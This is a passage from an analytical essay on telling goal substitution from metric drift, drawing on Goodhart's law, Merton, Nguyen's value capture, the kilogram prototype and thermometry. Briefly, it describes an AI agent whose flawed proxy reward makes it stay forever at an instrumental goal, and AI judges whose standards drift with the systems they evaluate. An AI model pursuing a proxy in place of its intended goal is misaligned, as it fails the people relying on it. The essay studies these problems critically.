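# Telling goal substitution from metric drift: whether anyone can still recognise a better measure

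## Metric drift, gaming and goal substitution

Goal substitution happens when a measure replaces the goal it was introduced to track. People who run organisations or train AI systems can seldom observe what they care about directly, so they measure something related, such as test results for learning, waiting times for good care, or ratings for helpful answers. Metric drift happens when the measure becomes less accurate over the years but everyone still remembers what it was for. Substitution goes further, because people then treat a high score as success regardless of what happens to the learning or the care. Without close inspection, the two can look alike, since both produce good numbers alongside poor results.

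For example, a hotel chain might ask every departing guest to score the stay from 0 to 10. The chain wants good service, meaning clean rooms, courteous staff and problems fixed the same evening. Good service is the *target property*, which is what people introduced the measure to track, stated without mentioning the measure. "Guests give us nines" would not qualify, because it refers to the score. The average score is the *proxy*, the observable quantity that managers use in place of the target property.

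Suppose the chain moves its survey from a card at the front desk to an email, and only very pleased or very angry guests reply. The average score now tracks service less closely. A regional manager who reads complaint letters notices that a hotel with a 9.2 has received many of them, and asks head office to repair the survey. This is *metric drift*, in which the proxy becomes less accurate but people still judge it by the target property. The letters give the manager an *independent standpoint*, meaning a person, record, theory or second measure that provides a way to assess the target property and whose errors do not follow those of the proxy. The manager has noticed an *error signal*, a perceived gap between the proxy's reading and the result of applying a standard that the manager accepts.

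In another version of the story, the survey works well enough, but bonuses depend on it, and receptionists tell guests at checkout that anything below a 10 will hurt them. Markey's *Dangers of Linking Pay to Customer Feedback* describes a real case in which a luxury car salesman, at the end of an otherwise excellent sale, showed the customer the survey that head office would send. He circled two questions and explained that a single mark below 10 on either could lose him top-seller status, the best cars and a bonus. Forrester's *Have CX Programs Lost The Plot?* also reports begging, shaming and selective sampling, and names pay tied to scores as the main cause. Both accounts come from consultancies, and neither indicates how common the practice is. *Gaming* means raising the proxy while knowing that this does not serve the target property. It damages the measure, but it is also evidence that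 the person doing it can still tell service from score, since the salesman would otherwise have had no reason to coach the customer.

Goal substitution doesn't require cheating. Staff at the hotel chain come to see the score as good service itself rather than a proxy for it, and new managers learn the job as a list of things that move the average. If a guest gives a 10 but writes in the comment box that nobody cleaned the room for three days, the manager records the stay as a success and believes it was one. Complaint letters may still arrive, but nobody reads them as evidence about service, because staff think the score already shows how good it is.

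Head office could receive the same spreadsheet in all three versions. All three could even occur at once in a single chain, with receptionists gaming the survey for a director who sincerely believes in it. Anyone diagnosing the problem therefore has to identify whose standard has changed, and can't do that from the scores alone.

### What Goodhart's law takes for granted

Most writing on failed measures starts from Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and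 Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Regressional failure comes from noise, as when a manager picks the top-scoring hotels, whose scores are partly due to luck. Extremal failure occurs at the end of the scale, where a relationship that held for scores between 6 and 8 may not hold at 9.9. Causal failure occurs when the manager's own intervention raises the score without changing the service, such as sending the survey just after a free breakfast. Adversarial failure comes from someone else with different aims, such as a receptionist whose bonus depends on the score.

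All four describe a gap between a proxy and a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the proxy and a goal that the optimiser intends. They represent the goal and the metric as separate functions, G and M. To describe a gap between them, someone must be able to refer to G.

Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, then ask what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy becomes more severe. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy falls towards zero among the selected cases. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. For example, if the discrepancy is independent of the goal and has a third of its variance, their formula implies that cases selected above a very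 high cut-off have an average goal value of about three quarters of the cut-off. In the strong form, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so very large errors are not especially rare, and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Harder selection then drives the goal towards its minimum. In both cases, a manager who saw only the proxy would see it rise.

The philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the same dependence in *Against Proxy Optimization* with a world whose worth is the sum of its happiness and its beauty, and whose resources for producing either are limited. A planner who starts with 3 units of each, and then maximises happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure, ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Total worth drops from 6 to about 4.25. Had the planner started with 2 units of each, the same policy would have raised total worth slightly, from 4 to about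 4.25. Judging whether the proxy did harm requires knowing total worth, which we can calculate here because Neth has defined it. Neth assumes that real people have true values that a proxy can miss, but not that they could write those values out in this way.

The standard remedies also assume that someone can still recognise a better measure. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, asks designers to specify metrics closer to the true goals and to stop people exploiting the difference between the reward system and those goals. This is sound advice for a hotel chain whose managers still know what good service is, but managers who no longer know could not begin either task.

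### Means that become ends

The sociologist Robert Merton described that loss in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) had already mentioned groups whose instrumental activities turn into ends in themselves, and the later essay explains how this happens. A bureaucracy works only if its officials behave reliably, so it cultivates a stronger devotion to rules than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer builds a margin of safety into a bridge. Careers, pensions and promotion by seniority reinforce the devotion. Officials then lose sight of the rules' purpose and treat them as absolute. When a case turns up that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, the official applies them anyway, and the habits that make the office efficient in general make it fail in that instance. Merton also observes that members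 of the group seldom fully realise this inadequacy unless they have detached themselves from what the rules mean to them, a point that matters more for diagnosis than the mechanism does.

Merton's illustration is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. The American authorities refused Balchen citizenship papers because the Antarctic expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the law required, although he had travelled on a ship flying the American flag to a base in a region that Americans had explored and claimed. The case does not quite establish Merton's point. The naturalization bureau said it had no authority to prejudge an international question by treating the base as American soil. Its officials may have thought the outcome absurd but felt bound by the law, in which case they had not lost sight of the rule's purpose.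 To know whether they had, one would have to learn what they could recognise as a better outcome, which cannot be inferred from the refusal alone.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a formal counterpart for artificial agents. Its agent can occupy a common state, an instrumental goal that is useful only as a step, or a terminal goal that is good in itself. The designer's proxy reward mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a small reward of its own. Reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward but then keeps the agent in the common state for a very long time. Staying at the instrumental goal forever yields an average of one twentieth of the large reward, which is more than the agent could average by pursuing the terminal goal, so the best policy under the proxy is never to leave. The outcome resembles Merton's official, but the designer put the mistake into the reward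 at the outset, whereas Merton's officials acquire theirs over a career.

Accounting researchers reached a similar idea by studying numbers rather than rules. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, use *surrogation* to describe managers losing sight of what a measure represents and acting as though the measure were the thing itself. Their earlier *Lost in translation* (2012) examined how pay contributes to this, and a later paper, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure is enough to cause it. The accounting work moves the problem from the culture of an office to the judgement of individual managers, which experiments can test.

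The definition of goal substitution is hard to apply because people who game a measure also act as though it were the thing itself. The accounting magazine Strategic Finance, in *let me explain!*, describes support technicians who work to raise the number of tickets they close per shift instead of resolving faults quickly and reliably. An observer could not tell from the closed tickets whether the technicians had forgotten about the faults or were looking after their pay. Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, distinguishes distorted decisions from the belief that the measure reflects reality better than it does. Bentley also notes that earlier research finds both in people who are paid on an imperfect measure. People who game a measure may therefore not keep their judgement intact.

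John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, offer the most general account. Their title refers to Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for rat tails and residents began to breed rats. They describe a regulator that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. The proxy then tends to diverge from the goal, which they call *proxy failure*. For pressure toward proxy failure to arise, scoring well must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not advance the goal. The agents need not intend anything, so the account also covers peacocks, embryos that secrete chemical signals of their own quality, and habits competing for dopamine in an addict's brain.

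John and colleagues explain why proxy failure often stops short of disaster. A company whose internal targets stray too far from what customers will buy loses money and may go bankrupt, so the market corrects the targets even if no manager understood what was wrong with them. They expect failure to last longer and spread further where the regulator faces few such pressures, as in some public institutions. But their account is general enough to cover regulators that may have no goal in mind. A peahen that chooses a mate by his tail need not represent the fitness of her offspring; biologists impute that goal to her because it accounts for her behaviour. Because an observer can supply the goal in this way, the account does not distinguish a regulator who remembers the goal from one who has lost it. For example, John and colleagues list Merton's displaced goals as a case of proxy failure, with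 junior bureaucrats as the agents and a senior bureaucrat as the regulator. On that reading the senior bureaucrat still has the original purpose in mind, but an investigator would need to find out whether that is true.

### Value capture and the test it contains

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen comes closest to stating what that investigator should look for. Nguyen's definition of value capture has three parts. An agent has values that are rich or subtle, or is still forming them. The agent's surroundings, typically an institution, offer an explicit, simplified version of those values. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the relevant domain. The agent can be a person or a group, and may have consented to the process.

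Value capture and goal substitution only partly overlap. Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, requires a metric that comes from outside, whereas a hotel chain can substitute the score on its own survey for its original goal. Nguyen also counts people who never held the richer value and took the metric as a shortcut. The chain's new managers are like this, because they never knew what the score was for, although the chain once did.

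Nguyen's main example, the *US News and World Report* ranking of American law schools, shows the difference between capture and responding to incentives. Drawing on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, Nguyen describes how schools that kept to a distinctive mission, such as serving a poor local community, fell in the ranking and lost applicants and donations. Most gave in to this pressure. Nguyen allows that their administrators may have done so while keeping their own values. But many prospective students seemed to care about the ranking directly and to let it decide what a good legal education was, taking the "best" school to be whichever ranked highest.

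Nguyen deliberately excludes from value capture cases where people "select, monitor, and adapt" a metric in the light of their richer values. Someone who wants to be fit, in a sense that is hard to put into words, might buy a Fitbit and aim for a daily number of steps because that is an easier target. After a few months, the wearer asks whether the steps have made them happier, improved their body's performance or made them feel less broken. If so, they carry on. If not, they put the Fitbit in a drawer and try another proxy. If the answer is mixed, they might add other goals alongside the steps. For Nguyen, this occasional review shows that the step count remains subordinate to the wearer's richer values.

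The review can show that only if the wearer is able to answer no to "am I fitter?" The reason for a no has to come from something other than the twelve thousand steps a day, such as sore knees, boredom or a friend's remark, and the wearer has to accept that such things count against the steps. The wearer also needs some ability to recognise an improvement, so that two swims a week could look better than another thousand steps. A person captured by the Fitbit might hold the same review every month and learn nothing from it, because they would answer the question with the step count. Nguyen's exclusion therefore marks the limit of a concept and also identifies abilities that an outsider can check for.

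Asking people what they value is not an adequate check, because their stated values can stay the same while a metric takes over their judgements. In what Nguyen calls application capture, academics still sincerely describe their aims as truth and understanding, but they judge each article by its citations and the journal's rank. The check has to use particular cases in which the metric and the richer value support different judgements.

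Nguyen's latest book, *The Score*, claims that metrics deprive people of the concepts they would need to see past them. Henderson, in "Metrics create hermeneutical injustice", finds this underspecified because the claim is a generic, like "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", and can pass as true without holding of every metric. Henderson's objection seems right, so it isn't safe to assume that a particular metric has this effect. Nguyen's own history supports the objection. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, Nguyen spent years assuming that success in philosophy meant climbing the journal rankings, grew so bored as to nearly leave the profession, and then gave up the rankings to follow curiosity instead. Although the rankings had taken over a great deal, Nguyen could still tell from the boredom that something was wrong.

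These abilities give two tests. The first is whether the people who use a proxy can still recognise a more accurate measure when offered one. The second is whether anyone can still notice that a case has failed on the target property when it scores well on the proxy.

The remedy depends on which problem the hotel chain has. If its survey has only drifted, the chain needs a better survey, and its managers can choose one. If the managers now equate good service with the score, they will think a better survey is worse because it ranks the hotels differently. The chain will then have to find or train someone who can recognise a better measure before it can replace the old one.

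## Establishing what the measure was for

Before asking whether a hotel manager recognises a better measure of good service, an investigator has to establish what good service was. This means describing the target property without mentioning the measure, dating the description, and finding evidence that people held that purpose at that date.

It is easy to write a circular statement of purpose by accident. The political scientist Peter Dahler-Larsen, in *Ingen kan sige sig fri*, gives the example of Denmark's BFI, a national system that awards points for research publications. Anyone who judges the BFI a success because BFI points have risen is using the system's own premises to evaluate it. "Danish universities earn more BFI points" therefore fails as a statement of purpose, because it could be true in a year when researchers had only split the same work into more papers. A better statement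 is "Danish researchers publish work that specialists elsewhere can build on." It could be false in a record year for points, and someone who had never heard of the BFI could understand it and complain that it wasn't happening. The BFI's founders may or may not have had that purpose in mind.

A statement of purpose can also be circular because one of its terms is defined by the measure. For example, the stated purpose may be "excellent research", while the ministry's glossary defines excellence as publication in the journals that earn the most points. A useful check is to imagine abolishing the measure and ask whether the statement would still describe something that could go well or badly.

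The date of a purpose statement matters because people who have worked under a measure for years may describe its purpose in terms they learned from it. If a manager writes a purpose statement in 2026 for a survey that began in 2011, it is mainly evidence of how the survey is understood in 2026. The memo that proposed the survey and the arguments it provoked would be better evidence. If the head of housekeeping objected that a question about breakfast would penalise hotels with no restaurant, anyone who took that objection seriously was judging the survey by something other than its results. Complaints from before the survey, such as one a guest wrote in 2009 about a filthy bath, are even more useful because they describe bad service and nobody could have framed them in terms of the score.

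It also helps to find out what the designers left out and why. Denmark's national school tests cover reading but not writing because, according to Dahler-Larsen, writing is too hard to mark automatically. If that is right, the target property is plausibly learning Danish, writing included, and the test was an incomplete proxy from the start. If the designers had left writing out because they wanted schools to teach only reading, the target of the same test would have been reading alone.

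The investigator should treat all this evidence with care. Founding documents are often written to win money or votes, and may list purposes that nobody meant to pursue. People who remember life before the measure may remember it too fondly. In *The Evaluation Society*, Dahler-Larsen (2015) associates critiques of evaluation with ideas such as "the authentic life before evaluation". The measure may also have had several purposes from the start. The hotel's owners may have wanted repeat bookings, while its managers wanted to find out which complaints were typical. In that case, the investigator should write a separate statement of purpose for each group and test each one, because a chain can lose one purpose and keep another.

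### If the measure defines the concept

This procedure assumes that the measure stands for something we can describe separately. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave a reason to doubt this. His Harvard laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before, at which every known gauge broke down, so he had no trusted instrument to check his readings against. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", namely those we use to measure it. This view became known as operationalism. The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that for Bridgman, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light were strictly two concepts. If the two methods gave the same numbers wherever both worked, he thought that was only a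 practical justification for using one name.

Suppose "good service" means whatever score the chain gets by emailing its guests and averaging their replies. Anonymous inspectors would use different operations, so they would be measuring a different concept, and their reports could not be a more accurate measure of good service. Chang credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with the general point that the most extreme operationalism makes any method of measurement automatically valid. Metric drift would also be impossible, because moving the survey from a card to an email would begin a new measurement rather than distort the old one. No one could substitute the measure for the goal either, because they would be the same thing.

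Bridgman himself admitted in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far" when taken out of context. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that the doctrine would endlessly multiply concepts of length and temperature, making it impossible to connect phenomena through general laws. For diagnosing a measure, though, the most useful reply is that people do many things with a concept besides measuring it.

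Chang illustrates this with the eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood, whose kilns were hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks at such temperatures and based a temperature scale on how much it shrank. Under strict operationalism, his scale could not be wrong. But when he converted it to Fahrenheit, it gave 21,877 degrees for his air furnace and put the melting point of silver at about four and a half times red heat. The chemist John Frederic Daniell replied that anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew how soon silver melts once it glows bright red. The extra fuel and stronger draught needed to melt it could not account for such a large rise in temperature. Burning fuel and ruining crucibles gave Daniell grounds to reject Wedgwood's thermometer without appealing to a better one, though neither is a way of measuring temperature.

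Good service is also connected to ordinary activity. Guests ask to change rooms, cleaners strip a bed again because the sheets are stained, and a night porter finds a plumber at eleven. An investigator can collect such cases without consulting the survey. Anyone who insists that only the score counts has to set these uses of the concept aside. Operationalism is therefore a poor account of what "good service" means to most people, though it describes fairly well how the score looks to a manager who has substituted it for the goal.

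### If the measure created the purpose

Dahler-Larsen's challenge is harder to answer, because in an institution a measure can help create what it measures. Dahler-Larsen uses the term *constitutive effects* for how evaluation shapes reality. Denmark's seven-step grading scale, for instance, marks students down for errors and omissions against stated goals. Dahler-Larsen finds that after some years under this scale, students argue that meeting the goals entitles them to high marks, and some begin to regard any other teaching as a waste of time. The scale has affected their idea of what teaching is for, as well as their behaviour in exams.

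Dahler-Larsen (2014), in *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicators*, rejects the common label for this, "unintended consequence", because it assumes that we can identify the intentions and that we know what a valid measure would capture. The designers may have worked long ago, in another part of a large system, without telling anyone what they meant to achieve. They may not have understood what they were starting. *Constitutive effects as a social accomplishment* (2012), an earlier article, argues that the phrase also often assumes good, rational intentions, which understates how much people fight over testing. The assumption about validity is just as questionable, because calling an indicator a poor measure of research quality requires knowing something about research quality, and researchers disagree about it.

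For this reason Dahler-Larsen distinguishes trivial from advanced measure fixation. Trivial measure fixation is the familiar case in which people chase an indicator at the expense of a quality they could have identified without it. The support technicians who close tickets instead of fixing faults are an example, if they know what a fixed fault is. In advanced measure fixation, people have no agreed idea of quality independent of the indicator, because the indicator has helped define what counts as quality. Advanced measure fixation overlaps with goal substitution but differs from it, since substitution requires an earlier goal for the measure to replace.

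The objection does rule out lazy diagnoses in which a critic supplies the purpose and then accuses the institution of forgetting it. But a dated statement needs identifiable people who wanted something the measure could fail to deliver, and their intentions don't have to be good, rational or unanimous. They don't need a complete theory of quality either, because agreement on clear failures is often enough to begin. For example, two teachers who disagree about which of two good essays is better can still agree that a third, copied from a website, shows nothing about the pupil's writing.

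Dahler-Larsen also concedes that constitutive effects may appear in such broad domains (content, relationships, time and world view) that a study could hardly conclude there were none. The concept helps researchers notice changes that a narrow evaluation would miss, but it can't show by itself whether a change replaced an earlier purpose, so the historical work remains necessary.

Sometimes the investigator will find no earlier purpose. A hotel's loyalty scheme might invent "platinum nights", and guests might collect them eagerly, although no one had wanted them before. If the founding papers, the early disputes and the earlier complaints reveal no purpose that anyone can state without referring to the measure, the investigator should conclude that the measure created a new goal. People can still argue about whether that goal is worth having, but they cannot say that the measure displaced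 an older one.

### A kilogram that could not be wrong

Few measures have come closer to Bridgman's doctrine than the old kilogram. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps in a vault outside Paris. If someone had filed some metal off the cylinder, its mass would still have been exactly one kilogram, and the mass of everything else, in kilograms, would have risen slightly.

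The founding declaration, as quoted in BIPM's *Historical perspective*, states that "this prototype shall henceforth be considered to be the unit of mass", but does not explain what the cylinder was for. Its purpose is clearer from other records. Davis (2003), in *The SI unit of mass*, notes that the 1875 treaty that created the BIPM also charged it with organising periodic comparisons of the national and international prototypes. In a history of the Bureau published in 1927, the physicist Charles Édouard Guillaume predicted that the definition would be stable to one part in a hundred million for 10,000 years. That prediction would be empty if the kilogram were whatever the cylinder weighed. Guillaume evidently wanted a unit of mass that stays the same over time, a purpose we can state without mentioning a cylinder.

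A study that began in 1939 raised the possibility that the prototype had lost some tens of micrograms. By the third full comparison, around 1990, most of the official copies stored beside it had gained about 50 micrograms relative to it in a century, or five parts in a hundred million. Of the 27 other prototypes compared, 22 also appeared to have gained mass relative to it. The BIPM gives a median difference of about 25 micrograms for the original set of national prototypes.

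By definition, the copies had become heavier. Nobody could tell from the weighings what had physically changed, because a lighter prototype and heavier copies produce the same readings. Davis reports that nobody had a plausible mechanism for either, and that the entire collection might be drifting together, although electrical measurements had not revealed any such drift. It was reasonable to suspect the prototype only because a wider theory connects mass to force, electricity and the number of atoms in an object. On that theory, a cylinder that sheds atoms loses mass, even if it is the legal standard.

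Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, already relied on this wider idea when they washed the prototype. Contamination builds up on platinum surfaces, and the 1889 definition, read literally, included that dirt in the kilogram. The committee that supervises the BIPM therefore decided that the definition referred to the cylinder just after cleaning and washing by the Bureau's method. According to *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015), a wash before the 2014 weighings removed 16.8 micrograms, which was not negligible.

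The 2014 results also complicated the case against the prototype. The differences between it and its official copies had changed by only 1 microgram on average since the previous comparison, so the earlier divergence had not continued. But the working standards the Bureau used for ordinary calibrations had all become lighter relative to the prototype, and the unit it maintained in practice was out by 35 micrograms. Comparing the working standards only with one another would not have revealed any loss they shared, so a comparison has to be independent as well as precise.

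In 2018 the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM, 2018) voted to replace the prototype by fixing the numerical value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, with effect from 20 May 2019. The reasons given in its resolution are that units should be uniform and accessible worldwide, stable in the long term and possible to realise in practice. They do not mention the prototype. From then on, the prototype's mass had to be determined by experiment and could turn out to differ from one kilogram.

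Laboratories can now determine the kilogram by physically different methods. One uses a Kibble balance to compare an object's weight with an electromagnetic force, and another calculates the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere from the atoms in it. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) gives the results of a comparison among ten institutes. They use a consensus value because their own results do not yet agree well enough for each to supply the unit alone. Since 1 March 2026, laboratories have had to subtract 12 micrograms from masses that they trace to the old prototype, a single cylinder. This adjustment has a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms, so it does not establish that the cylinder had changed. Metrologists did not need to prove that it had drifted in order to replace it. They could say what they wanted from a unit of mass, and they could see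 that they had no sure way to check whether a single cylinder provided it.

### Better thermometers without a true one

The people who replaced the kilogram could draw on mature physics, but early thermometer makers could not. On The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang explains that to check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, one would have to plot its volume against the real temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. A good theory of heat would also work, but testing the theory requires a thermometer too. The choice of liquid made a large difference to the readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of that name, reproduces a comparison of three thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

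Chang attributes the escape to *epistemic iteration*, in which investigators adopt a standard provisionally, use it to learn something, and then correct the standard in light of what they learned. For temperature, the first standard was the feeling of hot and cold. People then built thermoscopes, glass tubes of liquid without numbers, and trusted them because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Later they trusted the thermoscope over the feeling, and an old experiment shows one reason why. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope gives a single reading.

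In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault turned this demand for consistency into a test he called comparability, which checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another 354. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to roughly 340. Regnault could reject mercury for high temperatures without knowing the true temperature. He only had to assume that an object has one temperature at a time, so two conflicting readings cannot both be right.

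Testing for comparability can rule out an instrument but can't show that it is accurate, because instruments that all err in the same way would pass. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that Regnault had no final proof, and that someone had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on. Chang also acknowledges that iteration can reach a dead end, and gives alchemy as an example.

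A target property can therefore start out as rough as "warm". The hotel chain can reject a survey that gives the same hotel a 9 on paper and a 6 by email without a finished theory of service, if the guests and their stays were comparable. But it has less reason than Regnault to expect its better measures to converge. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, argues that temperature came to count as a quantity because it gave stable results that agreed across instruments and conditions, and that scales of well-being and mental health have not yet done this. If several sensible measures of good care keep disagreeing, an instrument may be bad, or "good care" may cover several things that need to be stated separately.

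### When people change their minds about the goal

People first accepted the thermoscope because it agreed with their sense of warmth, then trusted it over that sense when the two disagreed. The hotel staff who came to treat the score as good service itself made a broadly similar change. But the thermoscope was an improvement, so a diagnosis that counted every change of standard as a loss would wrongly include cases where people had learned something.

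A purpose that people reconsidered should leave different evidence from one they lost sight of. When people reconsider a purpose, they notice the change as they make it, give reasons that do not cite the score, and can still state the old purpose afterwards. They cannot weigh up a change they have not noticed. A reason such as "we now focus on the survey because our survey results have improved so much" does not count, because it relies on the score. And people who cannot state the old purpose cannot say what they gave up, even if they would have given it up willingly.

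The move from sensation to thermoscope meets all three conditions. The bucket experiment made the conflict plain, and it counted against sensation because the same water felt different to each hand, which anyone could discover without a thermoscope. The old standard is also still available. Someone who shivers while the thermometer reading stays the same can say "I feel cold", and may conclude that they have a fever.

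The kilogram went through a similar change long before 2019. A platinum cylinder made at the end of the eighteenth century was meant to represent the mass of a litre of water at its greatest density. When the BIPM's founders made the new prototype, they matched it to that cylinder for continuity. Metrologists later found that a litre of water falls about 28 milligrams short of a kilogram. They left the kilogram unchanged, but anyone can still state the original aim and calculate how far the unit is from it.

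These conditions separate deliberate changes from unnoticed ones, but they do not establish that a change was wise. A hotel chain could openly decide to offer worse service at lower prices, explain why, and remember what it used to offer. Its guests might object, but the chain would not have confused a measure with a goal. People can also invent reasons afterwards to meet these conditions, so minutes from the time of the change are better evidence than a manager's later account.

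Danish pupil plans, which are written assessments of individual pupils, are a harder case. Schools would ordinarily justify them as an aid to learning. Dahler-Larsen describes plans that tell a pupil only that they work well but could improve their spoken and written Danish, and doubts that many people expect such a sentence to help. According to Dahler-Larsen, the plans no longer have to help pupils learn, because they have become a right.

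This seems a legitimate revision. Rights are respectable reasons, and schools owe pupils some things, such as a fair hearing before an expulsion, even if these don't improve anyone's learning. The old purpose is also easy to state. It is harder to say what pupils have a right to. If families are entitled to know how their child is getting on, that is a new purpose that can be stated without referring to the plan, and the vague plan fails it just as it fails the old one. If pupils are entitled to have a plan, the purpose is circular, and a school with a plan for every child has succeeded whatever the plans contain.

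It is also unclear who noticed the change besides Dahler-Larsen, who writes as a critic of evaluation, not as someone who runs a school. A record of officials or parents arguing that families deserve an honest account of their child's progress, even if it does nothing for learning, would support the case for revision. Without such a record, Dahler-Larsen's description points more towards substitution, though it comes from one critic and quotes a single plan. An investigator could learn more by showing that plan to head teachers and asking whether the school had given the pupil what it owed them.

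## Choosing judges whose errors do not follow the measure

Head teachers who have written pupil plans for ten years might say that the vague plan gave the pupil everything the school owed. They could be right, or years of writing such plans could have lowered their idea of what a school owes. Before relying on someone's judgement of the target property, an investigator needs some reason to think that person would notice when the measure is wrong.

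### What independence means

An independent judge's verdicts can still be related to the score. If a hotel inspector and a guest survey both track service, the inspector will usually approve of the high-scoring hotels, because good service causes both results. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, make the same point about jurors. Two competent jurors tend to agree because both respond to whether the defendant did it. Their independence depends on whether their opinions remain related once we hold the truth fixed. If a shared cause such as sunny weather makes every juror more lenient, their votes to acquit guilty defendants will tend to coincide, even if the jurors have never spoken to each other.

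For the hotel chain, this means looking only at equally bad stays, some of which scored 3 on the survey and some 10. The inspector is independent of the survey if they are no more likely to approve of the stays that scored 10 than of those that scored 3.

A judge can fail this check without seeing the score. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a team of doctors who must decide whether a woman is pregnant and who all rely on one test, which gives a false negative. Each doctor may reason carefully, but they will probably all be wrong, and consulting more doctors about the same test won't help. In their model, a problem is either easy, meaning each person is more likely to be right than wrong, or hard, meaning the shared evidence misleads most people. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy, rather than certainty as in the classical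 jury theorem.

### How a measure reaches the people who might judge it

Practitioners know the most about the target property, but they also have the most contact with the measure. American college rankings show how that contact can affect their judgement. According to AGB, an association of university governing boards, 20% of a college's *US News* ranking in various categories comes from a survey of academics at other colleges. In 2024 the magazine sent it to 4,665 presidents, provosts and deans of admission, and almost a third replied. Bastedo and Bowman (2010), in *U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, found that published rankings affect later peer assessments, independently of changes in a college's quality and of its previous reputation, so the academics' answers partly repeated the magazine's own earlier rankings. This finding comes from a statistical model of past data, so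 it depends on how well the model captures quality. The finding is plausible, though, because few people know much about other colleges. AGB quotes Mitch Daniels, a former president of Purdue, who never filled in the survey because he "could not pretend" to know which of two universities had the better history department.

People at the edge of a field may be less influenced by its measures. *College Rankings as an Interorganizational Dependency* reports that rankings significantly influence administrators, faculty, alumni and out-of-state students, while foundations and industry are largely unaffected. A foundation officer who reads research proposals might therefore be a more independent judge of research than a dean. But funders may ignore a ranking because they care about something else, so their independence does not show that they can recognise good teaching.

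Newcomers have not yet learned to treat the job as a list of things that raise the score, but they may be there partly because of the measure. Bowman and Bastedo cite figures from 1995 in which over 40% of new college students said national rankings had been somewhat or very important in choosing where to go. A hotel chain that recruits new managers only from its top-scoring hotels would have a similar problem.

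The people a service affects have evidence that nobody else has. A hotel guest, for example, knows whether anyone cleaned the room. But they can also start to judge by the measure, like the Danish students who came to think that meeting the stated goals entitled them to high marks. Guests may also have chosen the hotel for its score or heard the receptionist plead for a 10. An investigator can reduce this influence by asking guests what happened during their stay instead of asking for another rating.

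Archived judgements from before the measure existed are free of its influence, so a later test uses an anchor, a fixed set of cases with judgements recorded in advance. But somebody decided which letters to keep, so the archive may not be representative. A present-day reader who equates service with the score may also dismiss a complaint from 2009 as fussy.

A second instrument helps only if it was not built from the first. If the chain builds an inspection checklist from the items that best predict survey scores, the bad hotels that score well on the survey will tend to score well on the checklist too. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives a possible example from AI. Its 13 AI judges had an average correlation of 0.71 on a dataset whose reference labels came from the language model GPT-4, compared with 0.49 on two datasets labelled by people. The paper attributes the higher figure to the judges having learned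 from similar scoring guides, though the datasets may differ in other ways.

Another AI model has no bonus to protect, but it may have learned from the same text or human ratings as the system it judges. Its standard may also change along with the system if developers keep revising the judge using outputs it has already approved. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong et al., 2026) discusses this problem.

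No candidate is ideal because, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems*, independence and competence are in fundamental tension. In the hotel chain, a manager with twenty years of experience has gained a good eye for service but has also spent those years in contact with the score. An investigator has to decide how to balance independence against competence, and two formal results help.

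### When each state reports only on itself

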